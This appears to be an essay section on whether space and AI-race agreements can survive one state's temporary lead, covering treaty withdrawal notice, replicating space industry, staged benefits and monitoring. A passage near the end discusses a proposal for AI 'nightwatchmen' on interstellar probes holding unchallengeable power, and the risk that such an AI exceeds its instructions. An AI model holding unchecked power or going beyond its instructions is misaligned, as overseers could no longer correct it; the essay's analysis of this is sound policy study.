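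The treaty gives other states some ways to see what a leader is doing. Under Article XI, governments agree to report the nature, locations and results of their activities as far as practicable. Article XII opens stations and equipment on the Moon and other bodies to visits from other parties, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. But a follower with no stations of its own would have little to offer in return, and might have no way to get there. The treaty also has no penalty for appropriation.

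Sandler (2025) writes in *Governing Outer Space* that the space treaties are the only rules that all spacefaring nations consistently observe. This is weak evidence that states will keep observing Article II, because no state has yet been able to profit much from breaking it. Sandler also sees no workable way at present to turn even widely accepted new norms into binding law, so states may have to rely on the 1967 treaty when mining becomes possible.

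### Is a year's notice long enough?

Under Article XVI, a state can leave the treaty by giving a year's written notice. That is twice the notice that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required, but the state doesn't have to give a reason.

A one-year notice period for withdrawal is longer than the current American lead in AI models, which most careful measurements put at four to eight months. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. If the United States gave notice because of a breakthrough, China would probably have a comparable model by the time the withdrawal took effect. Countries behind in AI could also use the year to prepare sanctions or their own expeditions, so a leader that withdrew lawfully would lose part of its advantage before it had taken anything.

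A year's notice gives incomplete protection. The leader would probably still have the better model after a year, since it would have kept working. It could also give notice long before it was ready to mine, and lose little by doing so. An intelligence explosion could make the notice worth much less, if the leader made more progress in one month than the followers could in the other eleven. A lead in rockets and mining machines could also last far longer than a lead in models. And the notice period doesn't stop a state from breaking the treaty without leaving it.

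### Could a modest lead take most of the solar system?

In a Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, Davidson asks whether a country with 60 percent of the world's economy could seize more than 90 percent of the solar system's resources, and leaves the question open. Such a country might get only about 60 percent, especially since the others would see that letting it take everything would leave them at its mercy. But the first country to arrive might be able to keep the rest out, or might persuade them not to resist by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty on Earth.

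The answer depends partly on how fast industry in space can reproduce itself. As a simple illustration, suppose two countries send out equally large sets of machines, but one does so seven months earlier. The machines build more machines at the same steady rate, and each country keeps whatever its machines reach first. When nothing is left to claim, the leader has the following share:

| Time for the machines to double | Leader's share |
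|---|---|
| 12 months | 60% |
| 6 months | 69% |
| 3 months | 83% |
| 1 month | 99% |

A seven-month lead is worth having if the machines double once a year, but it would still leave the follower a large share, whereas monthly doubling would leave the follower almost nothing. Davidson estimated that industry would take about a year to double soon after human-level AI, though an intelligence explosion could shorten that time. Distance could slow the machines down. For example, NASA's Psyche spacecraft left Earth in 2023 and is due to reach its asteroid in 2029.

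*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists other circumstances that would help one nation win. That nation might already have mines and factories in space, spend far more on space manufacturing than its rivals thought sensible, or build up slowly and secretly until they could no longer stop it. Its rivals might also be too busy surviving to invest.

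If the leader could take nearly everything and hold it, a single breach would end the repeated game. Expecting rivals to catch up in AI would then only give the leader a reason to break its agreements sooner.

If followers could contest the leader's claims later, the leader would still have a reason to keep its agreements. An asteroid mine is a fixed target that its owner must supply and defend for decades, while also protecting cities, trade and satellites closer to home. A leader that seized the best asteroids in 2040 might have to defend them in 2045 against states with the same technology and a good reason to ignore its title. But some resources would be used up before followers could contest them. If the leader had already turned an asteroid's metal into machines, retaking the asteroid would not recover the metal.

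Davidson points out that a rule of equal treatment might not be enough either. If one country temporarily produced 90 percent of the world's output and everyone claimed space resources in proportion to output, that country would turn its temporary lead into a permanent one without anyone breaking the rule.

Beyond the solar system, punishment for breaking an agreement would come too late to deter anyone. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives the example of a bargain between Earth and the Andromeda galaxy, where news of a breach would take about two million years to arrive. The post proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry an AI "nightwatchman" that would stop the colony from breaking a few basic rules. Governments would have to agree on this before the first launch, while all the probes were still within reach. They would also need AI so reliable that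 it could hold unchallengeable power in each colony without exceeding its instructions. The post tentatively opposes the idea without that guarantee.

### Terms that would help an agreement last

Agreements last longer when the benefits arrive gradually. Suppose two countries agree to split something worth 100 equally. If it is all available today, a country that cheats gets 100 instead of 50. If it arrives in ten yearly instalments of 10, and the other country can withhold the remaining instalments after a breach, the cheat gains only 5 in the first year and loses 5 in each of the next nine. With a discount factor of 0.9, those losses are worth about 28 today.

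The victim must be able to withhold the later lots. It can withhold chips, machine tools or access to its market, but not asteroids that only the leader can reach. A space agreement would therefore be stronger if mining rights were tied to trade on Earth, so that a state that seized an asteroid would each year lose trade it still needed.

The last lot is also a problem, because a country has nothing left to lose by cheating on it. Countries could avoid this by renewing an agreement regularly without fixing a final date. A pause with a scheduled end has some protection, since a country that cheats late may not have time to catch up before the other side restarts, though it could still begin the next race from a better position.

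Small steps help by making any single breach less valuable. In Gan's game, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2 and cooperation 2.5. If the terms reduced the value of the advance to 2.8, the necessary window would fall from 6.9 months to 3.3. That one-eighth reduction would help slightly more than halving the cost of monitoring. Plan A's shared ceiling could have this effect if the countries raised it a little at a time and inspected the results before raising it again. Publishing dangerous algorithms while only forbidding people to run them would have the opposite effect, because a cheater could use all of them at once.

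Breaches should be easy to see and possible to reverse. Large mining operations in space would probably be easier to observe than a secret training run, though harder to undo. Switching off chips that a state has used illegally doesn't erase what its researchers learned with them. Governments could allow for this by agreeing to respond to early signs, such as undeclared chips or unexplained launches of heavy equipment, with measures small enough that they would really use them. For example, a threat to suspend chip deliveries for three months is more believable than a threat to bomb most of a country's industry.

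The shares also need to look acceptable after the balance of power changes. In Gan's example, cooperation would last until month 18.9 with equal shares of control, but only until month 2.9 if the leader could expect 60 percent, because the follower would gain less from the agreement and more from a successful breach.

In space, the timing of claims could help an agreement outlast a temporary lead. Suppose a country produces 90 percent of world output for ten years and 50 percent for the next forty. If states divided everything in the first year according to output, the country would get 90 percent permanently. If they released an equal amount each year for fifty years and divided it by that year's output, the country would get 58 percent. That is less than it could seize during its lead, but it would have a recognised claim to its share when it was no longer strong enough to take one by force.

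A leader that already has 90 percent of world output is unlikely to propose this. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that agreement may be easiest on questions that aren't yet urgent, such as settlement beyond the solar system. States could likewise agree on rules for asteroid mining before it is practical, while none of them knows who will be ahead by then.

Lasting agreements would also need a way to settle later disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical post on Plan A, objects that the plan has no real procedures for making decisions, so its rules could come to depend on each country's bargaining power. A temporary leader would then expect worse terms whenever its rivals gained on it, and that fear can lead a declining state to act while it is still strong.
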